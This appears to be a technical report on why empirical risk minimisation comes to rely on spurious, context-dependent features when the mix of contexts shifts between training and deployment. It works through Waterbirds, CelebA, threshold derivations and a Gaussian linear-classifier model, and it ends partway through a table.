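# Why empirical risk minimisation relies on spurious features when the mix of contexts shifts

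## Contexts, features and the training average

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model from examples. It picks the candidate model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally in the average, so conditions that are common in the training data carry more weight than rare ones. A model can therefore do well on average by using a feature that works under the common conditions but misleads under the rare ones. Researchers usually call such a feature spurious. The model's accuracy falls if the rare conditions become common.

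*Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car travelling beside another car that brakes. Whether the self-driving car should brake too depends on whether there is a pedestrian crossing. At a crossing, the braking is evidence that someone hidden from the self-driving car's view is stepping out, so the self-driving car should stop. Elsewhere, the other car may be slowing to turn or reacting to an obstruction in its own lane, and a self-driving car that also brakes risks being hit from behind.

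The crossing and the open road are two contexts. A context is a condition under which examples arise, and it determines how features relate to the label, the answer the model has to predict (here, stop or carry on). The neighbour's braking is a context-dependent feature because it predicts the label in one context and is useless or misleading in another. A core feature, such as a pedestrian in plain view, relates to the label in the same way in every context. The painted stripes of the crossing are a context cue, a part of the input that indicates the example's context.

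### How the average weights each context

Suppose the training data hold n examples, of which n_maj come from the more common (majority) context and n_min from the rarer (minority) one. ERM minimises the sum of all the losses divided by n. Splitting that sum by context gives n_maj/n times the average loss in the majority context, plus n_min/n times the average loss in the minority context. Write p for the majority share, n_maj/n, and call an average loss a risk. The training risk of a model f is then

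R(f) = p × R_maj(f) + (1 − p) × R_min(f).

At p = 0.95, the majority risk counts nineteen times as much as the minority risk in the training average. A change to the model that lowers the majority risk by 0.01 lowers the average if it raises the minority risk by less than 0.19.

These weights follow from how the data was collected, without anyone having to choose them. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, write the objective with an adjustable weight on each group, and ERM is the case where the weights equal the groups' shares of the training data. Their example is a medical risk model trained on data from academic hospitals, where a minority group makes up 10% of the training data, and then used in a region where the same group makes up 30% of patients. ERM optimises the model for the training population, which differs from the patients it is used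 on.

The weights matter only if the two contexts favour different models. Asiaee and Aryan show that if one model is best for both, every weighting leads to that model given enough data, and the training shares are then the best weights because they give the least noisy estimate. If the contexts conflict, ERM weights their risks p to 1 − p. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves a short lemma about the model that minimises the share-weighted risk over the whole population. Any other model with different group risks must be worse for at least one group, since a model that was better for one group and no worse for any other would have a lower weighted risk. With two contexts, any model that does better in the minority context must therefore do worse in the majority one. The lemma covers only the models in the class being searched, and it assumes exact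 minimisation on the full population. A network fitted to a finite sample may well leave room to improve in both contexts.

### When the mix changes

A mix shift is a change in the shares of the contexts between training and deployment, with each context itself unchanged. Most of the literature calls it subpopulation shift. If A_maj and A_min are a model's accuracies in the two contexts and q is the share of the majority context in deployment, then

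deployment accuracy = q × A_maj + (1 − q) × A_min.

If a driving model is right 98% of the time at crossings and 40% of the time elsewhere, and crossings supply 95% of the examples, its overall accuracy is 95.1%. The same model's accuracy falls to 69% on an even mix and to about 43% if crossings supply only 5% of the examples, even though neither context has changed. In general, if the majority context's share of the examples goes from p to q, accuracy falls by (p − q) × (A_maj − A_min), where A_maj and A_min are the model's accuracies in the majority and minority contexts. A shift in the mix therefore lowers accuracy only to the extent that the model is better in one context than in the other.

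Because q is often unknown in advance, researchers also report the lower of A_maj and A_min, here called worst-context accuracy. Deployment accuracy always lies between the two, so it cannot fall below worst-context accuracy for any mix. Accuracy can be high on a test set with the same mix as the training data even when worst-context accuracy is very low, as with the 95.1% above.

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated a shift that changed the proportions of the groups but not the distribution within each group. Two majority groups each supplied 45% of the training data and two minority groups 5% each, while at test time every group had a 25% share. TabPFN, a pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts new rows from it, averaged about 66% accuracy across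 the groups and about 31% in the worst one. TabPFN does not fit itself to each new table by ERM, so the result is more useful for illustrating the shift than for explaining why ERM relies on spurious features.

A shift in the mix of contexts differs from the appearance of a context absent from the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, treats both as changes in the weights of a mixture. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions change. In what *WILDS* calls domain generalisation, the test domains are new, as when a tumour detector is applied to slides from another hospital or an animal classifier to pictures from another camera. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term attribute generalisation for the related case of an attribute with no training examples.

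In the training risk, an unseen context has weight zero, so the training data do not directly constrain what the model does there. Under a mix shift, the minority context has weight 1 − p, which may be small but leaves some evidence for a training method to use. The two cases become harder to distinguish as p approaches one, and Koh and colleagues note that a domain can appear in training so rarely that the problem does not clearly belong to either.

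### What makes a feature spurious

Some features are never reliable. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) describe a sample in which air pollution happens to follow the phases of the moon. The pattern disappears in a fresh sample. A model should ignore such a feature everywhere. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines spurious attributes this way, as ones that do not predict the label.

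The neighbour's braking does not fit that definition. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a model is dangerous at crossings if it always ignores the braking, and dangerous elsewhere if it always uses it. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the context, which a list of banned features cannot capture.

The statistician's test of causation also does not settle which features a model should use. In another of Bell and Wang's examples, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the textbook sense, but it is stable enough to make useful predictions. Bell and Wang surveyed how machine-learning papers use the word "spurious" and found that few rely on a causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise, differs from what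 a person would use, or does social harm. For mix shift, the relevant objection is failure to generalise, which depends on the contexts in which people deploy the model.

The distinction between primary and contextual features predates the current literature. In *Exploiting Context When Learning to Classify*, Turney defines primary features as those that carry information about the class by themselves, and contextual features as those that carry none by themselves but improve a prediction made from the others. A primary feature is context-sensitive when its relation to the class changes with a contextual feature. In diagnosing a faulty jet engine, for example, thrust is a primary feature and outside air temperature is a contextual one. The temperature alone carries no information about the fault, but it changes what a given thrust indicates. Turney trained on engine data from warm weather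 and tested on data from cold weather, and also did the reverse. This is closer to testing on an unseen context than to shifting the mix of contexts.

The word "context" is also used in different ways. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa*, use it for any attribute that does not define the class, such as colour or background. In this report, a grassy background that appears in most pictures of people throwing things is a context-dependent feature, and the context is the condition that determines whether grass predicts the action well or badly.

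### Waterbirds and CelebA

Waterbirds is one of two image datasets that recur throughout this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is waterbird or landbird. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of landbirds against a forest. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

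CelebA contains about 200,000 celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the attribute that may mislead the model. In CelebA, the imbalance comes from the photographs themselves. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts for both datasets, and the shares below are calculated from them.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Training share | Test images | Attribute matches label |
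|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | Yes |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | No |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | No |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | Yes |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 | No |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 | Yes |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 | Yes |
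| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 | No |

Each row is a group, the literature's term for one combination of label and attribute. In Waterbirds, the two groups whose background matches the bird form the majority context, with 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, and the other two form the minority context, so p = 0.95. Landbirds make up about 77% of each context in training and about 78% in the test set. The change from training to test is therefore very nearly a pure mix shift, from p = 0.95 to q = 0.5.

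Waterbirds has no separate context cue, unlike the driving example, where a model can detect a crossing in the camera image before working out whether to stop. The context in Waterbirds is whether the background matches the bird, which a model can determine only once it has recognised the bird.

Even in Waterbirds, the background is sometimes useful evidence. Ghosal and colleagues made a version of the dataset in which they blurred and cropped the bird in about 5% of images. A model that always ignores the background loses accuracy on those images.

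The value of p for CelebA depends on how the majority is defined. If it consists of the faces whose attribute matches the label (blond women and non-blond men), p is only 0.55. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) counts only blond men as the minority, so p is above 0.99. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) defines majority and minority separately within each class, which fits CelebA best. Women make up 94% of the blond faces, so p = 0.94 for that class, while the non-blond faces are split almost evenly between women and men. In the training set, about 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond, so a model does better on average if it is less likely to predict "blond" for men, but it then makes more errors on blond men.

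Papers on these datasets mostly report worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four group accuracies. It can be much lower than worst-context accuracy because a context pools two groups. If a model correctly classifies 95% of landbirds on water but only 60% of waterbirds on land, its accuracy in the minority context is 87% when the two groups are weighted by their training counts.

The Waterbirds test set is balanced, so Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its training share. A network they trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy by this measure and 60.0% accuracy in its worst group. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, as its small size suggests, its errors lowered the average by less than half a percentage point. For CelebA, worst-group accuracy is often computed from only 180 test images of blond men, so a difference of a few points between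 two models may be noise.

Waterbirds and CelebA are both reasonable datasets for studying this question. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) checked whether ERM fails unevenly across a benchmark's groups, whether the benchmark separates competing remedies, and whether it agrees with other benchmarks of similar difficulty. Both datasets did well on all three checks. However, remedies' scores on one correlate only mildly with their scores on the other, so a result on either dataset alone is weak evidence about other problems.

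### Three causes to keep apart

A model trained by ERM can come to rely on a context-dependent feature for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

One cause of this reliance is the training average itself. Even with unlimited data and perfect minimisation, the model with the lowest p × R_maj + (1 − p) × R_min may rely on the spurious feature, because the gain in the majority context outweighs the harm in the minority one. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple Gaussian model, where ERM does worse than chance in the minority context as p approaches one.

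Limited data can also cause this reliance. An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example, so its training risk can be almost zero in both contexts. The average weighted by p and 1 − p is then almost the same for all such models. The Waterbirds network with 60.0% worst-group test accuracy classified every training image correctly, including all 240 in which the bird and background do not match. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that such models tend towards solutions that memorise few examples. A model that uses the background and memorises the exceptions can need less memorisation than one that learns to recognise the birds.

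The path of training may also explain why a model relies on spurious features. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps, and it may learn an easy feature long before a harder one. If training stops early, or if the gradients become small once the model fits most examples, the model keeps relying on the easy feature even though a better solution exists.

Experiments can distinguish these explanations. Collecting more data at the same p should weaken the effect of limited data but not the effect of the training average. Training for longer on the same data changes only how far optimisation has progressed.

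## Why the lowest average error can come from the wrong feature

Suppose the training data are unlimited and the optimiser always finds the model with the lowest average loss. This rules out limited data and the path of training as causes. If the model still relies on a context-dependent feature, the cause must be the training average or the class of models that training chooses from. Two features are enough to produce this failure.

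### Two features and a threshold

Suppose the label has two values that are equally common in each context. A core feature matches the label 80% of the time in both contexts. A context-dependent feature matches it 95% of the time in the majority context and 5% of the time in the minority context. Given the label and the context, the two features are independent. The model receives both features but not the context, and its loss is its error rate.

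In the pooled data, the context-dependent feature matches the label with frequency

0.95 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

The model should predict the label both features point to when they agree, and follow whichever feature is right more often when they disagree. The core feature is right 80% of the time, and the context-dependent feature is right with probability 0.05 + 0.9p. The best rule therefore follows the context-dependent feature when 0.05 + 0.9p exceeds 0.8, or when p is above 5/6 (about 0.833).

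Comparing the gains and losses gives the same threshold. A model that switches from the core feature to the context-dependent one gains 15 points of accuracy in the majority context (from 80% to 95%) and loses 75 points in the minority context (from 80% to 5%). The switch raises average accuracy when 15p > 75(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 5/6.

Accuracy in each context therefore changes abruptly at the threshold. At p = 0.83, the best rule is right 80% of the time in both contexts. At p = 0.84, the best rule is right 95% of the time in the majority context and 5% in the minority one, and its average accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points higher. At p = 0.9, the best rule is right 86% of the time on the training mix, but 50% on an even mix and 14% on a mix where the training majority supplies a tenth of the examples.

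The core-feature rule has the best possible worst-context accuracy at every p. On an even mix of the two contexts, the context-dependent feature is right exactly half the time and adds nothing to the core feature, so no rule that uses only these two features can average more than 80%. A rule's accuracy in its worse context cannot exceed this average, so it is also at most 80%. ERM stops choosing the core-feature rule when p exceeds 5/6 because it minimises average error on the training mix.

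More generally, let the core feature be right with probability g, and the context-dependent feature with probability h in the majority context and l in the minority context. ERM switches to the context-dependent feature when

p > (g − l) / (h − l).

A feature that is useless in the minority context takes over at a smaller majority share than one that is misleading there, because switching to it loses less accuracy in that context. If the feature is no better than chance in the minority context (l = 0.5), the threshold falls from 5/6 to 2/3. Above that threshold, accuracy is 95% in the majority context and 50% in the minority context.

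If the core feature is at least as reliable as the context-dependent feature is in the majority context, the threshold is one or more and ERM never switches to the context-dependent feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies an extreme case, in which the core features determine the training label exactly and the spurious features predict it only imperfectly. If the model class can use the core features fully, minimising average error cannot by itself explain why a model relies on the spurious features in such a problem.

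### Reliance before the threshold

Accuracy does not reveal all of a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Classification networks usually minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the minimiser outputs the true probability of each label given the input. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows that when two features are independent given the label, the log-odds of the label given both features are the sum of the log-odds given each one, minus the log-odds of the label before seeing either, which are zero when the labels are balanced.

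In the example, the core feature always adds ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, to the log-odds of the label it indicates. At p = 0.7, the context-dependent feature adds about 0.75. That is too little to change the predicted label, so accuracy is 80% in both contexts, but the model is overconfident when that feature indicates the wrong label. Its average log loss is 0.44 higher in the minority context than in the majority context. At p = 0.9, the context-dependent feature adds about 1.82, which outweighs the core feature, and the gap in log loss is 1.13.

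*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label to what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. The context-dependent feature fits this definition exactly if the training mix is uneven and the deployment mix is even. The definition excludes the most damaging shift, where the minority context becomes the common one, because the feature is then still informative in deployment, but with its meaning reversed.

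### Trained networks that match the calculation

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* includes a similar example. The core feature matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. The other feature matches it 95% of the time in one training domain, 70% in another and 10% in the test domain. If the training domains are the same size, the other feature is right 82.5% of the time in training, so the rule with the lowest average error follows it and should score 10% in the test domain. A three-layer network trained by ERM scored 9.9%. Invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain, scored 74.9%.

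In another version of the experiment, the core feature directly influences the spurious one, so the two are not independent given the label. ERM scored 11.6% in this version, so its failure does not depend on independence, although assuming independence makes the arithmetic easier.

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images where the task is to tell digits below five from the rest. The dataset's labels contain deliberate errors, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Background colour predicts it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in a third. An ordinary network scored 84.6% on data like its training data and 10.2% in the third environment.

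The best possible score on the training mix is 85%, so the network's score was close to optimal. This result depends on the label noise. Without it, the shape would be more reliable than the colour, and using the colour would not improve the accuracy of a model that read the shape perfectly.

### Adding a context cue

The model now receives a third input, a context cue that is correct 90% of the time. Given the context, the cue is independent of the label and the other two features.

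At p = 0.9, an example whose cue indicates the majority context really comes from it with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. The context-dependent feature is then right about 94% of the time, and the best rule follows it. If the cue indicates the minority context, the two contexts are equally likely: 9% of all examples are majority examples with a wrong cue, and 9% are minority examples with a correct one. The context-dependent feature is right half the time on these examples, so the best rule follows the core feature. Accuracy in each context is then

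majority: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5%

minority: 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 80% = 72.5%.

Without the cue, accuracy at this p was 95% in the majority context and 5% in the minority context. Using the cue lowers majority accuracy by 1.5 points and raises minority accuracy by 67.5 points, so average accuracy rises from 86% to 91.4%. ERM learns to use the cue because doing so lowers the average error, even without any special weighting of the minority context.

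The protection ends when the majority context is common enough. The cue indicates the minority context for 10% of majority examples and 90% of minority examples. If the rule follows the context-dependent feature on these examples too, accuracy rises by 1.5 points in the majority context and falls by 67.5 points in the minority one. This raises average accuracy when 1.5p is greater than 67.5(1 − p), or p > 45/46, about 0.978. Above that share, the best rule ignores the cue, and minority accuracy falls to 5%.

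| Cue | Majority share p | Best rule | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 to 0.833 | Follow the core feature | 80% | 80% |
| None | Above 0.833 | Follow the context-dependent feature | 95% | 5% |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.5 to 0.643 | Follow the context-dependent feature, or its opposite if the cue indicates the minority | 86% | 86% |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.643 to 0.978 | Follow the context-dependent feature, or the core feature if the cue indicates the minority | 93.5% | 72.5% |
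| Right 90% of the time | Above 0.978 | Follow the context-dependent feature | 95% | 5% |
| Perfect | Any p below 1 | Follow the context-dependent feature, or its opposite in the minority | 95% | 95% |

The rule with the lowest average error ignores a cue that is right with probability t when p/(1 − p) exceeds 5t/(1 − t). At p = 0.95, a cue must be right more than 79% of the time to affect the model's decisions. At p = 0.99, it must be right more than 95% of the time. A cue that reduces errors in the minority context in one dataset may therefore have no effect in a more imbalanced one.

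### Why a perfect cue makes the mix irrelevant

A single identity explains all the rows of the table. Let x be everything the model sees, including any cue, and let c be the context. The probability of a label y given the input is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | x, c),

where the sum runs over the contexts. P(y | x, c) is the probability of the label when both the input and the context are given. A mix shift leaves each context unchanged, so this term does not depend on p. The majority share enters only through P(c | x), the probability of each context given the input. By Bayes' rule,

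P(majority | x) / P(minority | x) = [p / (1 − p)] × [P(x | majority) / P(x | minority)].

At p = 0.95 the first factor is 19, so an input must be more than 19 times as likely under the minority context as under the majority context before the minority context becomes more probable.

When p = 0.9 and there is no cue, the two features disagree in 23% of majority examples and 77% of minority examples. An input whose features disagree therefore comes from the majority context with probability 0.207/0.284, or 73%. Among such inputs, the context-dependent feature is right 83% of the time in the majority context and about 1% of the time in the minority one. Weighting these rates by 73% and 27% gives 61%, so the best rule follows the context-dependent feature. If a 90% cue indicates the minority context, the probability of the majority context drops to 23%. The context-dependent feature is then right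 only 20% of the time, so the best rule follows the core feature.

With a perfect cue, P(c | x) is either zero or one, so only one term of the sum is left and p disappears from the prediction. The mix also has no effect if P(y | x, c) is the same in every context, since an average of equal numbers does not depend on the weights. For a model class that can represent P(y | x), the mix therefore matters only if some inputs leave the context uncertain and P(y | x, c) differs between the possible contexts for those inputs.

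Müller and colleagues use the term "source component shift", from *Dataset shift in machine learning* (2009), for problems in which the environment affects both the input and its relation to the label. Their example is a classifier that diagnoses disease from magnetic resonance images made by different brands of scanner. If the edge of the image shows which brand made it, the classifier can already adjust for the brand, and a separate brand label adds no information.

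### Cues from neighbouring examples

The cue can also come from outside the input. Examples often arrive in batches from a single context, such as scans from one hospital or letters by one writer. The other examples in a batch can then be used to identify the context, even if they are unlabelled.

In the two-feature example, the features agree in 77% of majority inputs and 23% of minority inputs. A model could check whether the features agree in most of five unlabelled neighbours from the same context. This test identifies the context correctly about 92% of the time, or about 96.5% with nine neighbours, which makes it more accurate than the 90% cue.

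Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this idea in *Context is Environment*. They use "environment" for what this report calls a context, and "context" for the unlabelled inputs that come before the one to be classified. Their method, in-context risk minimisation, trains a transformer on sequences of inputs from one environment to predict each label from the current input and the earlier ones. The transformer estimates the label's probability given both, whereas ordinary ERM estimates P(y | x), pooled over environments.

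Gupta and colleagues prove that, as the sequence gets longer, the method's log loss approaches that of a model given the true environment. They assume that the neighbours eventually provide all the relevant information about the environment. The method then outperforms ERM whenever the environment contains information about the label that the input lacks. With no neighbours, it behaves like ERM.

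Their results on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each writer is an environment, fit this account well. ERM averaged 79.3% on new writers and scored 59.0% on the worst one. The context-aware model averaged 78.7% with no neighbours and 87.2% with 25, and its accuracy on the worst writer rose to 69.3%. The same transformer trained without neighbours averaged 77.4%, so the architecture does not explain the gain. When the researchers trained on sequences that mixed writers, average accuracy with 25 neighbours was only 81.1%.

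On Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from several hospitals, the method scored 92.0% with no neighbours, against 68.6% for ERM, and mixing the hospitals in training made almost no difference. This improvement, however, cannot come from a cue about the test hospital. Both datasets also use new environments for testing, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for its value under a mix shift.

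Müller and colleagues prove that neighbours can help only if the environment cannot be identified from the input alone and the label still depends on the environment once the input is given. They tested both conditions. In PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single image is almost always enough to identify its source, and neighbours brought no benefit. In OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects, a single image is often not enough, but even a model given the true source did no better.

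Colored MNIST meets the conditions for a useful cue, because it is impossible to tell from one image whether the link between colour and label has reversed. Müller and colleagues combined the ordinary network with a shape-only model, and switched to the shape-only model when a set of images looked unlike the training data. The combination scored 84.1% on the training mix and 73.1% in the reversed environment. When the switch relied on a single image, accuracy in the reversed environment was 14.0%. They assumed that a shape-only model was already available, but obtaining one is often the main difficulty in practice.

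Extra columns in a table may also provide a cue. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider a hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the label, and has a different distribution in each environment. Under their assumptions, adding variables that carry information about the hidden variable makes the relation between inputs and label more stable, even if the added variables do not cause the label.

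Their experiments on real tabular data give this only modest support. The accuracy of boosted decision trees in new environments was 69.9% with only the variables that the researchers were confident were causes of the label, 76.7% with arguable causes added, and 77.0% with all variables. For a neural network, adding the remaining variables to the confident and arguable causes lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 73.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from variables that may themselves be causes.

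A good cue does not reduce reliance on the context-dependent feature. With a perfect cue, the best rule in the two-feature example uses that feature for every prediction and reverses its meaning in the minority context. Gupta and colleagues warn that a context-aware model could adapt to a harmful correlation because the correlation predicts well in a particular environment. A cue helps if the objection to a feature is that it fails to generalise, but may make matters worse if the objection is that using the feature is unfair.

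### The gap between contexts as p rises

The two-feature example has a jump, but other problems may change more smoothly. Kim and colleagues prove that in both cases the minority risk minus the majority risk never falls as the majority share rises, provided that training finds the exact minimiser within a fixed class of models.

The proof needs only two inequalities. Let f₁ be the minimiser at share p₁, and f₂ the minimiser at a larger share p₂. Write D_maj for the change in majority risk from f₁ to f₂, and D_min for the change in minority risk. Since f₁ has the lowest average at p₁, moving to f₂ cannot lower that average:

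p₁ × D_maj + (1 − p₁) × D_min ≥ 0.

Since f₂ has the lowest average at p₂, moving from f₁ to f₂ cannot raise that one:

p₂ × D_maj + (1 − p₂) × D_min ≤ 0.

Subtracting the top line from the bottom one gives

(p₂ − p₁) × (D_maj − D_min) ≤ 0.

Because p₂ is larger than p₁, D_maj cannot exceed D_min. The gap R_min − R_maj is therefore at least as large for f₂ as for f₁.

The same inequalities imply the slightly stronger result that, as p rises, the majority risk never goes up and the minority risk never goes down. D_maj can't be positive, because D_min would then be positive too, and f₂ would be worse than f₁ at p₂. D_min can't be negative, because D_maj would then be negative too, and f₁ would be worse than f₂ at p₁.

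Kim and colleagues state the result for a spurious feature that equals the label in one context and its opposite in the other. The proof does not use that assumption, so the result holds for any two contexts, including ones with no spurious feature. The result describes how the gap changes but does not identify the feature responsible. It is also consistent with a constant gap, which occurs with a perfect cue.

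The effect of raising p also depends on which context has the higher risk when the model is trained on an even mix. If the risks are equal, the minority context's risk is at least as high as the majority's at any higher p, and the gap stays the same or grows as p rises. If the minority context is easier, the majority context starts with the higher risk, and raising p may narrow the gap at first.

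A shift in the mix raises average error in proportion to the gap. The gap never falls as p rises, so a shift of a given size raises the error at least as much for a model trained on a more lopsided mix.

The guarantee applies to the loss that training minimises, so it covers accuracy only if training directly minimises the share of wrong answers, and networks are rarely trained that way. In the two-feature example, the gap in log loss grows steadily from p = 0.5, while the gap in accuracy stays at zero until p = 5/6. For a restricted model class trained on log loss, the proof does not rule out the accuracy gap shrinking over some range of p.

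Finite data weaken the guarantee further. In an overparameterised network the training gap can be close to zero at every p, so the inequalities hold but do not constrain the errors on new examples. The proof also requires f₁ and f₂ to be true minimisers, so it has little bearing on a network whose training stopped early. Experiments in which more imbalance helped the minority context do not contradict the proof, because that effect comes from how gradient descent learns.

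### When failure is possible with unlimited data

If the model class can represent P(y | x), the minimiser can fail under a mix shift only if the context is ambiguous, meaning that some inputs could have come from either context and the best prediction for them differs between the two. Without such inputs, the minimiser gives the best prediction in both contexts for any value of p.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reaches a matching conclusion for covariate shift, where the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. It compares a training set with an ideal one that contains every combination of label and spurious attribute equally often, such as cows and camels in both deserts and pastures. If every input in the ideal set can also occur in training, the most compact representation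 that retains all the information about the label is the same for both. If some inputs are missing, the representation learned in training may include spurious features or leave out useful ones. Under a mix shift with p below one, unlimited training data would contain every input, but a real dataset may not.

Waterbirds is close to this harmless case. The bird is normally visible, so the picture is enough to determine the label even when the background doesn't match. At p = 0.95, if we ignore the unequal numbers of the two birds, a model does better on average by following the background alone only if it recognises the birds less than 95% of the time. A low score on waterbirds on land is therefore weak evidence that minimising average error is at fault, unless the model is poor at recognising birds.

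The driving example is similar when the camera can see the crossing. With unlimited data, a flexible network trained by ERM would learn to respond to a neighbour's braking at crossings and ignore it elsewhere. Ghosal and colleagues argue that reliable driving needs extra information about the context, and ask people to mark which features matter in some training examples. If the crossing is visible, these annotations could help because ordinary training may fail to find the right rule, even though that rule also has the lowest average error. Better training on the same images cannot remove the ambiguity when the crossing is hidden.

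A model class may also be unable to change how it uses a feature from one context to another. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives an example with two Gaussian features, where the best linear rule weights the spurious feature positively in one group and negatively in the other. A single linear classifier has one weight per feature. A context cue can raise or lower the classifier's score but cannot reverse the sign of the spurious feature's weight, so the classifier can fail in the minority context even with unlimited data and a perfect cue.

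## Accuracy in each context for a linear classifier

A linear classifier's accuracy in the minority context depends on the size of the spurious feature's weight relative to the core feature's. Ghosal and colleagues analyse a model with two contexts and Gaussian features, in which the accuracy in each context has an exact formula. The formulas show how heavily the classifier must rely on the spurious feature for its minority accuracy to fall below chance, and what ERM converges to as the majority context's share approaches one.

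### Two contexts with Gaussian features

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability in both contexts. After a change of units, the classifier receives three numbers that are independent given the label and the context. N(a, v) denotes a normal distribution with mean a and variance v.

| Feature | Majority context | Minority context |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, the core feature | N(my, 1) | N(my, 1) |
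| x₂, the context-dependent feature | N(my, γ) | N(−my, 1/γ) |
| x₃, the context cue | N(c, η²) | N(−c, η²) |

The signal has strength m, and γ is between zero and one. In the majority context, x₂ carries the same signal as x₁ with less noise, but in the minority context its signal is reversed and its noise is much larger. The cue x₃ carries no information about the label, but it identifies the context almost perfectly when η is small compared with c.

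In the paper, each feature is a vector of d numbers. Ghosal and colleagues show that ERM puts weight only along the direction in which the two labels differ, because weight in any other direction adds only noise. Projecting each vector onto that direction leaves one number per feature. Here, m is the length of the mean vector divided by the standard deviation of the core noise.

With m = 1 and γ = 0.1, a classifier that uses only the core feature x₁ is correct 84.1% of the time in both contexts. The sign of x₂ matches the label 99.9% of the time in the majority context but 37.6% in the minority context. Flipping the sign to account for the reversal would give only 62.4% accuracy in the minority context, which is why Ghosal and colleagues count x₁ as the only useful feature there.

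ERM chooses the weights with the lowest average exponential loss, e^(−y × score). This loss is small when the score has the same sign as the label, and it grows very fast as mistakes become more confident. Ghosal and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to at most one, which affects the result.

### Why the cue cannot switch a feature off

The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and predicts +1 if it is positive. The cue x₃ can shift this score but cannot change the weight on x₂.

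*Feature-wise transformations*, an article on how neural networks combine their inputs, explains that giving a linear layer an extra input is equivalent to adding a bias that depends on that input. Using the extra input to scale another feature requires multiplication.

Moving the score does not help in this model, because the two labels are equally common in each context. A shift towards +1 helps the examples labelled +1 and harms an equal number labelled −1. Under the exponential loss, the net cost has a simple form. Any weight on x₃ multiplies the loss in both contexts by the same factor,

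cosh(w₃c) × e^(w₃²η²/2),

which is greater than one unless w₃ is zero. ERM therefore gives x₃ no weight at any majority share, even if the cue is perfect. If the classifier also received the product of x₂ and x₃, a weight on that product would raise the effective weight of x₂ in one context and lower it in the other.

### Deriving the two accuracies

A prediction is right when y × score, called the margin, is positive. With w₃ = 0, the margin is w₁(yx₁) + w₂(yx₂).

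In the majority context, yx₁ has mean m and variance 1, and yx₂ has mean m and variance γ. The margin is then normal with mean m(w₁ + w₂) and variance w₁² + γw₂². A normal variable with mean a and variance v is positive with probability Φ(a/√v), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Let k = w₂/w₁ be the reliance ratio, the weight on the context-dependent feature divided by the weight on the core feature. If w₁ is positive, dividing the mean and the standard deviation by w₁ gives

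majority accuracy = Φ( m(1 + k) / √(1 + γk²) ).

In the minority context, yx₂ has mean −m and variance 1/γ. The same steps give

minority accuracy = Φ( m(1 − k) / √(1 + k²/γ) ).

Since Φ(0) is one half, minority accuracy is below one half exactly when k is greater than 1. At k = 1 the two signals cancel in the minority context, and the classifier does no better than chance. This threshold is the same for every m and γ, but it depends on the two features having means of equal size. If x₂ were measured in units half as large, its values would double and the threshold would be k = 1/2.

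| Reliance ratio k | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (best for the minority) | 81.6% | 85.3% |
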